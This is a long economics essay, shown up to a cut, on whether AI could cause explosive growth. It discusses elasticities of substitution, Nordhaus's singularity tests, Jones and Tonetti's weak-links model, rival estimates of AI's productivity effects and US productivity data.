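If computing becomes 20 percent cheaper and buyers respond by using 10 percent more of it, they spend 12 percent less on it. They would have to use 25 percent more to keep their spending the same. A sector can therefore produce more every year while becoming a smaller share of the economy.

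In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) show that information technology's share of value added in the American private business sector rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computers spread almost everywhere over the same quarter-century, but "rapid price declines dominate", as Jones writes in his slides for a May 2026 talk. If the technology improved by 20 percent a year throughout, its contribution to annual growth would have dropped from 0.86 to 0.60 percentage points.

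Whether computing's share of spending rises or falls as computing gets cheaper depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input or good replaces another when relative prices change. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two quantities divided by the percentage change in their relative price. If computing gets 10 percent cheaper relative to everything else, and people use 5 percent more of it relative to everything else, the elasticity is 0.5 and computing's share of spending falls. If the elasticity is exactly one, the extra quantity offsets the lower price and the share doesn't change. If it is above one, the share grows as the price falls.

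### The cost disease

The simplest place to see the consequences is on the demand side of the economy, where consumers choose what to buy. Nordhaus imagines an economy that makes two goods, information and handicrafts, from the same all-purpose input. Productivity grows at a fast rate *h*₁ in information and at a slow rate *h*₂ in handicrafts, and prices fall accordingly. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two goods, the ratio of information's share of spending to that of handicrafts changes each year at the rate

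(σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂)

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which a sector starts with 4 percent of spending and improves by 20 percent a year while the rest of the economy improves by 1 percent. Both rates compound continuously.

| Elasticity | Share after 20 years | Total growth after 20 years | Share after 50 years | Total growth after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.04% | 1.0% |
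| 1 | 4% | 1.8% | 4% | 1.8% |
| 1.25 | 9.7% | 2.8% | 31% | 6.9% |

The top row shows the cost disease, or Baumol effect, in which slowly improving sectors take a growing share of spending and so slow overall growth. William Baumol developed the idea in the 1960s, partly with William Bowen in work on the performing arts. A string quartet needs four players, as it did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with wages in industries where productivity has risen greatly. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If audiences keep going anyway, activities like concerts make up more of the economy, and total growth slows towards the rate at which their productivity improves.

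Nordhaus calls the opposite case, in the bottom row, "growth euphoria". Consumer spending on computers has shown some signs of it. Computers became about 10 percent cheaper each year relative to other consumer goods, and their share of consumption rose from about 2.0 percent in 2000 to 2.6 percent a decade later, which is what an elasticity of 1.25 would produce. If computers improved by 10 percent a year, that increase would have raised the sector's contribution to consumption growth only from 0.20 to 0.26 percentage points. Across all consumption, Nordhaus estimates that changing shares have slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, a mild case of the cost disease.

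Even in complete growth euphoria, total growth does not exceed the growth rate of the information sector, which is 20 percent in the example. It approaches that rate as information takes up more and more of consumers' spending. Consumers use up what they buy, so more output this year does not make next year's output grow faster.

### What changes when computers are an input

The ceiling disappears on the supply side, where firms use computers to produce other things, including more computers. In Nordhaus's model, output *Y* depends on two inputs. One is information capital *K*, whose productivity *A* rises at a constant rate *h*. The other is labour *L*, which stands for all the remaining inputs and grows at the rate *n*. Firms invest a fixed fraction *s* of output in new information capital, and a fraction δ of the old capital wears out each year:

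Y = F(AK, L) and dK/dt = sY − δK

Output then grows at the rate

α(h + growth of K) + (1 − α)n

where α is capital's share of income. This is Hulten's weighted sum again, with the addition of capital that the economy pays for out of its own output. The share α is not constant, though. With a constant elasticity of substitution σ between the inputs, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share is proportional to

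(AK/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Effective capital per worker, *AK*/*L*, keeps rising as the technology improves, so everything depends on the sign of the exponent.

If σ is below one, the exponent is negative and capital's share falls towards zero. Output growth falls to *n*, the growth rate of labour, and output per worker stops growing. Information technology may keep improving as fast as ever, but further improvement has almost no effect on output.

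If σ equals one, the exponent is zero and the share never changes. Capital ends up growing at the same rate as output, which is *n* + α*h*/(1 − α). With a share of 4 percent and improvement of 20 percent a year, information capital adds 0.83 points to growth. That is slightly more than the 0.80 points of the first example, because some of the extra output buys more computers. The contribution stays the same every year for as long as the technology keeps improving at that pace.

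If σ is above one, capital's share tends towards 100 percent, and output becomes proportional to *AK*. Output is invested in more capital, which produces more output, and each new unit of capital is more productive than the last. Apart from depreciation, capital then grows at a rate proportional to *A*. Since *A* grows exponentially at a constant rate *h*, the growth rate of capital also grows exponentially, without any speeding up in the technology. Nordhaus calls this a singularity because growth has no upper bound, although output, like Kurzweil's double exponential, never becomes infinite.

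This result surprised Nordhaus, so he checked it with a simulation. He kept labour constant, let technology raise capital's productivity by 10 percent a year, and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth had passed 20 percent a year by the time capital's share reached about 80 percent, and after about 70 years it exceeded 200 percent a year, the top of his chart. Wages were also growing by 200 percent a year by year 80, although workers' share of the total shrank towards zero. He notes that growth takes much longer to accelerate if effective capital rises more slowly.

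With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share rises only with the fifth root of effective capital per worker. For capital's share to go from one-third to two-thirds, effective capital per worker has to rise a thousandfold. An economy approaching this kind of singularity could therefore spend decades looking much like one with an elasticity of one. Nordhaus's own estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States cannot reliably distinguish it from one, so they do not show which of his three cases applies.

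### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti divide production more finely, into tasks. A machine can fully replace a worker within a task, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing enough of another. The tasks in shortest supply are weak links, which hold down total output however productive the other tasks become.

The idea goes back partly to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Conversable Economist gives the example of a car. Some of its parts could probably withstand a speed of 300 miles an hour, but the car can go only as fast as the other parts allow.

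To find out how much weak links matter, Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive overnight. Let *V* be the output of these tasks and *U* the output of all the others. Total output *Y* satisfies

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = aU^((σ−1)/σ) + bV^((σ−1)/σ)

Because σ is below one, the exponents are negative, and as *V* becomes infinite the last term shrinks to zero. In a competitive economy that term was a fraction *s* of the right-hand side, where *s* is the share of total costs that went to the improved tasks. A fraction 1 − *s* is left. Solving for output gives

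new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, whose share of GDP is about 2 percent, and to cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of that pays for cognitive work, so *s* for cognitive work is one-third. The table shows the resulting increases in GDP.

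| Elasticity between tasks | Infinite software | Infinite cognitive work | Infinite cognitive work, with everyone it replaces doing other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% | 406% |

The formula assumes that the output of all other tasks stays the same, so the people whom the perfect machines replace do nothing else. The right-hand column instead assumes that they all move to the remaining tasks and are as productive there as the people already doing them, which changes the exponent to 1/(1 − σ). That is optimistic, because an accountant cannot easily become an electrician, so the truth probably lies between the last two columns. At an elasticity of 0.3, the gain from infinite cognitive work could be anything from a fifth of GDP to more than three-quarters.

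Hulten's theorem is very inaccurate for changes this large. If the economy did ten times as much cognitive work and everything else stayed the same, applying the theorem with the original share of one-third would more than double output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output would rise by only 43 percent. Increasing cognitive work from ten times the original amount to infinity would add only another 7 percentage points. Most of the gain comes early because spending quickly shifts to the tasks that have become relatively scarce.

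The conclusion about software holds even at an elasticity of 0.9, where infinite software would raise GDP by only 20 percent. The conclusion about cognitive work is much more sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.9, the same formula gives a 38-fold increase in output, and at one the gain is infinite. Weak links would therefore contain the effects of AI only if the elasticity is well below one.

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. They cite a survey by Gechert and colleagues, who argue from earlier estimates for a mean elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to cheaper capital by automating whole tasks. This makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

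They also take the falling income share of information technology as a sign that the elasticity is below one. The fall is consistent with that, but it was smaller than their value of 0.3 would suggest. If the technology became 10 percent cheaper each year relative to everything else, as computers did for consumers, an elasticity of 0.3 would have cut its share from 4.3 percent to less than 1 percent in 25 years. The share fell only to 3.0 percent, which under the same assumption corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.85. Jones and Tonetti's model can explain the difference, because in it computers keep taking on new tasks, which raises their share while falling prices reduce it.

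### Two estimates for AI

Acemoglu uses Hulten's theorem to estimate how much AI will raise American total factor productivity over ten years. He multiplies the share of GDP that comes from affected tasks by the average cost saving in those tasks, and gets a total gain of at most 0.66 percent. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use different numbers in the same formula and get a gain about ten times as large.

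| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of total costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | about 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The largest part of the gap comes from exposure, the share of tasks that AI could affect. Acemoglu starts from a study in which GPT-4, a language model, rated some 19,000 task descriptions. He keeps only the tasks in which AI could affect more than half of the activities, and weights occupations by their total wages. Aghion and Bunel prefer a study based on the abilities each job requires, which finds a much higher share. That study does not weight tasks by their contribution to GDP, but Aghion and Bunel assume that doing so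 would make little difference.

Acemoglu's estimate of how much AI use would be cost-effective and that of Aghion and Bunel both draw on research on computer vision, which found that automation would be worthwhile in 23 percent of exposed tasks. Acemoglu applies this figure to AI in general for the next ten years. Aghion and Bunel object that this assumes the cost of using AI will not fall. They argue that the share will reach about half within the decade if computing costs keep falling by 22 percent a year. Acemoglu had already argued that cheaper chips do not reduce the cost of automation by the same proportion, because other inputs become bottlenecks. When he assumes further declines in chip costs as a check, the total gain stays around 0.9 percent.

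Acemoglu estimates the savings by averaging the results of two experiments. In one, people using ChatGPT finished short writing assignments 40 percent faster. In the other, customer-service staff given an AI assistant resolved requests about 14 percent faster. Aghion and Bunel use the gain of about 25 percent that the customer-service staff reached after a few months, and include an experiment in which programmers worked 56 percent faster. Acemoglu left the programming experiment out of his main estimate because its task was unusually well suited to the tool. He suspects that even his figure is too high, since the experiments tested easy tasks with clear measures of success. Allowing for harder tasks lowers his estimate to 0.53 percent.

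Aghion and Bunel's figures are better reasoned where they allow for falling costs and for people learning to use the tools. Their exposure figure is harder to defend, because it replaces one broad classification with another. Their range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year shows how much the formula's result depends on the inputs chosen. Other estimates fall mostly between the two papers' main figures. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?*, which models how gains in one industry spread to the industries that buy from it, gives 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. A review by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, gives 0.3 to 0.7 points for the United States.

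None of these figures is close to explosive growth, but no inputs could make the formula produce it. Even if AI eliminated the entire labour cost of every task in the economy, the formula would give a gain of 57 percent over ten years using Aghion and Bunel's labour share, or less than 5 percent a year. The formula is a reasonable way to estimate the effects of tools that save some people some time, but it cannot test the claim that machines might replace people altogether, because that change is far too large for Hulten's theorem to apply.

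Both papers also exclude AI's effect on research. Acemoglu thought large scientific advances from AI were unlikely within ten years, while Aghion and Bunel describe their estimate as a possible lower bound because it leaves this effect out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the omission the biggest problem with Acemoglu's paper. It argues that even a modest change, such as more fields using heavy computing to make discoveries, could double productivity growth.

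### When machines take over new tasks

The main objection to these calculations is that they use today's cost shares and elasticities, which may change when machines begin to do something new. A faster computer lowers the price of something that already has a small share of spending, but when a machine takes over a job, the money that used to go to that job's wages is spent on the machine instead. This explains the entire difference between infinite software and infinite cognitive work in Jones and Tonetti's table, where the share *s* rises from 2 percent to a third.

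The elasticity between capital and labour can change for the same reason. If machines keep moving into new tasks, firms can replace labour with capital much more readily than they can replace one task with another. The elasticity that matters in Nordhaus's two-input model could then exceed one, even if the elasticity between tasks stayed at 0.3. Nordhaus warns against treating intelligent machines like earlier technology. He points out that cutting the number of pilots in an aeroplane from two to one doubles labour productivity, but cutting it from one to zero makes labour productivity infinite.

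Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes similar criticisms of Jones and Tonetti's model, in which new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey argues that in practice speeding up the scarcest tasks brings the greatest rewards, so research should concentrate on them. He also suggests adding "digital workers" as a third input, alongside capital and human labour. Firms could increase their number by investing, which would help offset the slow growth of the human workforce. Some bottleneck tasks may also need people and machines together, in which case better machines would make the people doing them more productive. Coey concedes that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

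These replies weaken any forecast that holds the shares fixed, but they do not remove the weak links. Once machines take over a task, it starts to get cheaper, and with an elasticity below one its share of spending shrinks, so spending moves to the tasks machines still cannot do. With an elasticity of 0.3, making the tasks behind 95 percent of the economy's costs infinitely productive would multiply output by only 3.6 if the output of the other tasks stayed the same. New tasks may also appear. Nordhaus describes a race, modelled earlier by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, between automating old tasks and inventing new ones that people do better than machines.

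The economy speeds up, then, only if machines take on new tasks faster than the tasks they already do shrink as a share of the economy. Much of the disagreement about AI is about when that will happen. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, accepts much of his argument but expects automation to come sooner. It therefore predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario.

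## What do the productivity figures show?

If weak links hold output down, very fast progress in computing should raise total productivity only modestly. Most of the US figures, which cover more than half a century, measure labour productivity, or output per hour of work. Labour productivity rises with total factor productivity (TFP), but also when workers get more equipment or better training.

### The productivity paradox

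American labour productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year between 1959 and 1973, but by only 1.5 percent a year over the next two decades, while computers spread through offices and factories. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the productivity paradox.

One early explanation was that there were too few computers to affect productivity much. According to Nordhaus, they made up only 0.7 percent of the private capital stock in 1990. Other economists thought that firms needed time to reorganize around computers.

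Growth accounting estimates how much each kind of capital, including computers, adds to labour productivity growth. It multiplies the growth of that capital per hour worked by the capital's share of income. If computers earn 3 percent of all income and their quantity per hour grows by 20 percent a year, they add 0.6 percentage points to labour productivity growth. Industries that make computers also raise labour productivity growth because their own TFP rises so fast.

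Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh did this for the private economy in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (2008). The first column of figures is in percent a year, and the others are in percentage points. The last column shows what remains after subtracting the two contributions of information technology.

| Period | Labour productivity growth | From using information technology | From making it | From everything else |
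|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1973 | 2.82 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 2.52 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.49 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 1995–2000 | 2.70 | 1.01 | 0.58 | 1.11 |
| 2000–2006 | 2.50 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 1.54 |

Information technology's contribution to productivity growth more than doubled after 1973, from 0.30 to 0.65 percentage points, but overall growth fell because the contribution from everything else dropped by 1.7 points. On this accounting, computers were already adding to productivity growth when Solow made his remark. That supports the suggestion that the country needed its whole series of inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent.

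Information technology's contribution became visible in overall productivity growth after 1995. Growth rose by 1.2 percentage points, and information technology accounted for more than three-quarters of the rise. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel reached a similar result in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), attributing about two-thirds of a one-point rise to information technology. But even at its peak, information technology added only about 1.6 percentage points to annual growth.

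These figures depend on the assumption that computers earned a normal return. If firms wasted money on computers during the dot-com boom, growth accountants would still credit the computers with a contribution and record the waste as lower TFP. The method also does not show what firms would have bought instead.

The revival faded in the mid-2000s. One reason was that computers began improving more slowly, at least by official measures. Nordhaus reports that TFP growth in the industry that makes computers and electronics fell from 11.0 percent a year in 1987–2000 to 4.5 percent in 2000–2014. Labour productivity in the whole nonfarm business sector grew by 1.5 percent a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019, about as slowly as during the original paradox.

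### The upturn since 2019

Productivity growth has since picked up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 2.3 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. That is 0.8 percentage points higher than in the previous business cycle, but almost the same as the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. After nearly seven years, output per hour is about 5 percent higher than it would have been at the previous cycle's pace.

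Productivity grew 2.4 percent from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, slightly above the 2.1 percent in an earlier Bureau of Labor Statistics notice, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the latest quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020, but quarterly rates are unreliable. The first estimate for that quarter was 3.6 percent, and most of the revision came from new output figures.

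AI could have contributed to this in two ways. People who use it may get more done in an hour, and companies add to output when they build and equip data centres. The second effect can occur even if using AI makes no one more productive. It adds less to GDP than the companies spend, because many of the chips and servers are imported, and GDP excludes imports.

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated in 2025 that using generative AI might have raised American labour productivity by up to 1.3 percent since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They used surveys in which people reported how much time AI saved them. The actual effect may be smaller, since people may overstate their savings or spend the saved time on something else. The estimate is about a quarter of the 5 percent productivity gain since 2019, but almost half of that period came before ChatGPT, and use of AI has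 grown since the survey.

Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated in September 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of GDP but accounted for 92 percent of its growth in the first half of that year. Furman cautioned that other kinds of spending would probably have grown faster without the boom. His calculation also does not subtract imported equipment. It therefore measures how much of the growth in spending went into computing, not how much slower the economy would have grown without data centres.

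In 2024, Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 0.07 points, which would explain less than a tenth of the 0.8-point improvement. Aghion and Bunel forecast 0.68 points, which would explain most of it, but their forecast is for a decade of use and doesn't show what caused the improvement in 2020 or 2021. The figures so far are compatible with a contribution of either size.

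### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus asked whether there was any early sign of a coming economic singularity. In his model, where information capital readily replaces labour, several quantities should start changing long before growth becomes extreme. In his 2017 draft, he checks six predictions against American data, most of which end between 2012 and 2015.

The model requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one. Earlier estimates range from 0.7, for American manufacturing, to 1.25. Nordhaus's own estimate for 1948–2014 is 1.08 if technical progress favoured neither input, and 0.66 if it steadily favoured one of them. He called the result ambiguous. The requirement may also be too strict. *Data-Driven Automation*, a theoretical paper from 2026, does not need it. In its model, machines generate data that help automate more work, which pays for more machines, and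 output becomes infinite at a finite date.

The model predicts that productivity growth should be rising, but it was not. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) had increased from the late nineteenth century to a peak in the 1950s, then slowed greatly, and averaged 1.0 percent a year between 2000 and 2014. Nordhaus considered rising productivity growth the model's most important prediction, but a poor way to identify the cause of an acceleration, because productivity growth can speed up for many reasons.

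One of Nordhaus's tests was whether capital's share of income was rising towards 100 percent. The share rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000, so he counted the test as positive. However, he measured capital income as all income other than pay, which includes depreciation and part of what self-employed people earn from their own work. Some economists attribute much of the increase to housing or to measurement error.

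The capital stock should also grow faster and faster relative to output, but the private capital stock shrank relative to output in every period he examined, by 0.2 percent a year in the most recent one, 2000–2012. Software and computers did grow relative to output, but more and more slowly. For software, the rate fell from 18 percent a year in 1960–1990 to 3 percent in 2000–2012.

Information capital should make up a growing part of the capital stock. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property together rose from 4.6 percent of private capital in 1960 to 9.1 percent in 1990 and 10.1 percent in 2012. Nordhaus counted this rise as a positive sign. But most of the increase after 1990 came from software and research, while the share of computers fell from 0.7 to 0.5 percent.

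Finally, he looked for rapid progress that the statistics might have missed. Suppose airlines' computers improve much more than statisticians recognize. The airlines will then produce more than their recorded inputs can explain, and the difference will appear as TFP growth in air transport. If this were happening widely, TFP should have accelerated in many industries that use computers. Between 1987 and 2014, only the computer and electronics industry stood out, with TFP growth of almost 8 percent a year. Air transport came second with 2.7 percent, and TFP did not accelerate across industries in general.

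Two of the six results were therefore positive, and Nordhaus used them to estimate a date. He defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, a lower threshold than Davidson's 30 percent. In his simulation, growth reaches that rate when capital receives about 80 percent of income. If capital's share kept rising as it had since 2000, it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. He found that information capital would take more than a century to reach 80 percent of the capital stock, or about 140 years at its average growth rate since 1960.

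These dates are much weaker evidence than the tests. The 80 percent figure comes from a single simulation with an elasticity of 1.25. In that simulation, capital's share rises faster as growth picks up, so a straight-line projection would give too late a date if the model were right. If housing caused the rise in capital's share, the trend would have nothing to do with a singularity and couldn't be used to date one.

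The version that Nordhaus published in 2021 reaches much the same conclusion using a different set of tests. Davidson counts seven, of which five are negative and two point to about 2100. One test is whether wages are growing faster, and a forum discussion, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, also lists whether capital is rapidly becoming cheaper. The draft included data on both but did not count them as tests. Nordhaus also worded the published conclusion more cautiously. The draft's summary says that the tests suggest the singularity is not near, whereas the published introduction, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), calls this a "tentative conclusion" and presents the tests as a source of early warnings.

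It is uncertain how early the warnings would come. Davidson expects national figures to give earlier warning than GDP growth alone, but later warning than figures on the economic value of machine learning. That value could grow very fast while still a tiny part of the economy. Because of Nordhaus's results, he lowered his probability of explosive growth by 2040 but left it almost unchanged for the second half of the century. These adjustments seem about right, since the data end in 2014, before most of the AI progress that people now have in mind.

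### The same tests in 2026

Newer figures are relevant to most of the tests, though some are only roughly equivalent to the series Nordhaus used. The last row shows one of the tests the published version added.

| Sign of a coming singularity | Nordhaus's result | Newer evidence | Result now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of capital and labour above one | Ambiguous | Recent estimates of 0.3 to 0.7, cited by Jones and Tonetti | Leans negative |
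| Rising productivity growth | Negative | 2.3% a year since 2019, up from 1.5% | Weakly positive |
| Rising capital share | Positive | 47.3% of nonfarm business output, the highest since 1947 | Positive |
| Rising share of information capital | Positive | Information technology's share of value added down from 4.3% to 3.0% since the dot-com boom | Doubtful |
| Faster productivity growth outside information technology | Negative | Manufacturing productivity up only 0.3% a year since 2019 | Negative |
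| Faster wage growth | Negative | Real hourly pay up 0.7% over the latest year | Negative |

The clearest change is in productivity growth, which has risen instead of falling. But it has only returned to its long-run average, as it did in the late 1990s without accelerating further. A singularity would require growth to keep rising past that average. The improvement is also in labour productivity, which can rise because firms buy more equipment, while Nordhaus relied mainly on total factor productivity (TFP).

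The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that workers received 52.7 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share in a series that begins in 1947. Nordhaus counts the rest, 47.3 percent, as capital income. In his own series, capital's share was no higher than about 42 percent in 2015. If the two series are comparable, capital's share has risen by roughly half a percentage point a year since then, as he projected. At that pace, it would not reach 80 percent until the 2090s.

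Information technology probably did not cause this rise. Capital's share of national income has been growing, while information technology's share, by Jones and Tonetti's measure, has been shrinking. Much of the recent increase seems to have come from profits, which rose 18.7 percent per unit of output in nonfinancial corporations over the latest year. AI could cause high profits, but so could weaker competition or prices rising faster than pay.

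The test for information capital is the one whose result is most likely to change soon, because companies are investing so heavily in data centres. A larger stock of computers would be consistent with either a coming singularity or a repeat of the dot-com boom. Computers' share of income would later distinguish the two, since it keeps growing in Nordhaus's model as computers become cheaper, but it shrank after the dot-com boom.

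Manufacturing productivity is a useful check on claims that AI or computing is already transforming the whole economy, because statisticians can count physical goods fairly well. It grew by an average of 2.0 percent a year between 1987 and 2026, but it has hardly grown since 2019 and fell slightly over the latest year. The upturn in total productivity must therefore have come from other sectors, where output is often harder to measure.

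### Could GDP be missing the gains?

Hal Varian, whom Hanson had invited to the 1998 debate, later became Google's chief economist. In 2015 he argued that productivity in Silicon Valley was exploding and that the statistics failed to show it. His argument is plausible in principle. A phone now includes a camera, a map and a flashlight that people once bought separately, and search engines are free to use. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so if they miss an improvement in quality, they overstate the price increase and understate growth.

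Nordhaus used the camera as an example. The camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 to make and took pictures as good as those from a separate camera costing $100 to $200. People around the world also took about twenty times as many photographs as before. He roughly estimated that the statistics missed a benefit of $25 billion a year in 2015.

The unmeasured gain from the camera is large for one product, but small compared with the slowdown. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, calculated that the economy would have produced about $3 trillion more in 2015 if productivity had kept growing as fast as it did between 1995 and 2004. Filling that gap would take more than a hundred unmeasured gains as large as the camera's.

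Syverson found that published estimates of the value people get from the internet fall far short of $3 trillion. He also found that productivity slowed in dozens of countries, by amounts unrelated to how much information technology they produced or used. If unmeasured digital goods explained the slowdown, it should have been worst in the countries that produced or used the most.

The statistics can also miss only a limited amount of output. Businesses bought 77 percent of information technology goods and services in 2002, and consumers bought the rest. If the statistics understate how much a business's computers have improved, the benefit should still appear in that business's measured output. Only improvements in what consumers buy can be missed entirely, and these purchases were about 2.5 percent of GDP. Nordhaus supposed, as an upper bound, that statisticians understate productivity growth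 in these products by 10 points a year. Total growth would then be 0.25 points too low. (He prints 0.025, which appears to be a slip.) Productivity growth fell by about 1.5 points after 2004, so even this upper bound would explain only a sixth of the fall.

A weakness of this argument is that it covers only what consumers pay for, and many digital services are free. In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf accepted that services such as Google and Facebook bring people large benefits, but argued that most of these benefits improve people's free time and are not market output. They also estimated that the gains were too small to make up for the slower growth of the market economy.

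They also found that correcting for understated improvements in computer hardware makes the slowdown in labour productivity larger. Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it got worse when growth slowed. But statisticians had also understated these improvements before 2004, when the United States made more of its own hardware, so the correction adds more to growth in 1995–2004 than in later years.

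Mismeasurement is even less able to hide a singularity. If output grew by 20 percent a year while the statistics showed 2 percent, true output would be more than twice the measured figure after five years. Free services could conceivably be worth that much to their users, but the economy would also need far more energy, equipment and buildings, or would have to have found a way to grow without using much more of them. Either change would be hard to overlook.

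### How fast the machines improved

The accounts that credit computers with a percentage point or so of growth treat automation as buying more capital. Machines get better at the tasks they already do while also taking over tasks from people, and Jones and Tonetti tried to separate these two changes. The latest version of their paper, from March 2026, covers about 70 years of the American economy and 40 years of some industries.

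In the model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving quickly while the worker would have improved slowly. In all the sectors studied, machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at individual tasks.

This gap is consistent with slow growth in the total. TFP growth in the model is capital's share of income multiplied by the gap, plus the combined growth of labour productivity within tasks and of everything else. For private business, Jones and Tonetti find that the combined term has been about −0.1 percent a year since 1950. With a capital share of one-third and a gap of 3 points, TFP growth is

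⅓ × 3% − 0.1% = 0.9% a year

which is close to the rate Nordhaus found for 2000–2014. So in this account, nearly all TFP growth comes from machines.

Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken on another task. TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have shrunk as a share of spending.

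*Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk the two gave in February, attributes "around half" of past economic growth to automation. The two figures need not conflict, because the first is about TFP and the second is about all growth, including growth from more capital and more hours of work. The paper describes its numbers as preliminary.

The 87 percent result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that machines improve 3 percentage points a year faster than people, capital per worker grows by 2 percent a year, and capital starts with a third of income. Continued automation keeps capital's share at a third, but if automation stops, the share changes with the abundance of effective capital, as in Nordhaus's formula. Over 73 years, stopping automation would remove the following fraction of the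 TFP growth that machines bring.

| Elasticity between tasks | TFP growth lost |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 68% |
| 0.75 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 13% |

The first row nearly matches Jones and Tonetti's result, which suggests that the simplified version includes the factors that produce it. The other rows are less certain, because a different elasticity would also change the estimate of how fast machines have improved. Still, the claim that most past growth came from machines taking on new tasks seems to hold at an elasticity of 0.5 but fails at 0.75.

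The weakest part of the accounting is the measurement of automation. No official record shows which tasks machines took over in which year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They call this a "heroic measurement". Deep Research can draw only on what people have written down, and they have written more about the disappearance of elevator operators and typists than about small changes in how a warehouse works. It may also have trouble dating changes that took decades.

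Output and income shares show only the combined effect of better machines and more automated tasks. When the elasticity is below one, spreading capital over more tasks makes it look less productive in the aggregate, because each task needs some of it. Jones and Tonetti use ChatGPT's answers to remove this effect and estimate how fast the machines themselves improved, so an error in those answers would carry over into the main result. If ChatGPT overstates how many tasks machines took over, Jones and Tonetti will also overstate how quickly machines improved. They must also assume that firms automate tasks where labour is more expensive than average, which is plausible but hard to check.

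Even with these doubts, the accounting is a reason for caution about one of Nordhaus's tests, which uses capital's share of income. Machines taking on new tasks and falling prices push that share in opposite directions. These effects can cancel for decades, so the share could stay steady despite a great deal of automation. A rising share, like today's, could mean that machines are taking on tasks faster than before, or just that profits are high.

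## How fast do innovations spread, and does economic growth set the pace?

A machine can take over a task only in firms that have installed it, and many firms take years or decades to do so. According to the objection from slow growth, this delay happens because the economy grows slowly. Growth does help spread some innovations, because they come built into equipment and firms buy more new equipment when the economy grows fast.

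### Technology built into equipment

In 1960, Robert Solow published a model in which technical progress affects production only through new machines. A loom that a mill bought in 1950 keeps its 1950 technology until the mill scraps it, even if better looms are available by 1960. Economists call such equipment vintage capital.

Suppose that the number of machines grows at the rate *g* and that a fraction δ wears out each year. To replace the worn-out machines and expand the stock, firms have to buy *g* + δ new machines a year for every machine they own. Machines that are now *a* years old date from a time when purchases were smaller by a factor of exp(−*ga*), and only a fraction exp(−δ*a*) of them survive. Their weight in today's stock is therefore (*g* + δ)exp(−(*g* + δ)*a*), which gives

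mean age = 1/(g + δ)

share newer than T years = 1 − exp(−(g + δ)T)

The table applies these formulas to three illustrative rates of wear.

| Share that wears out each year | Mean age, 2% growth | Mean age, 7% growth | Under five years old, 2% growth | Under five years old, 7% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (buildings) | 25 years | 11 years | 18% | 36% |
| 5% (typical machinery) | 14 years | 8 years | 30% | 45% |
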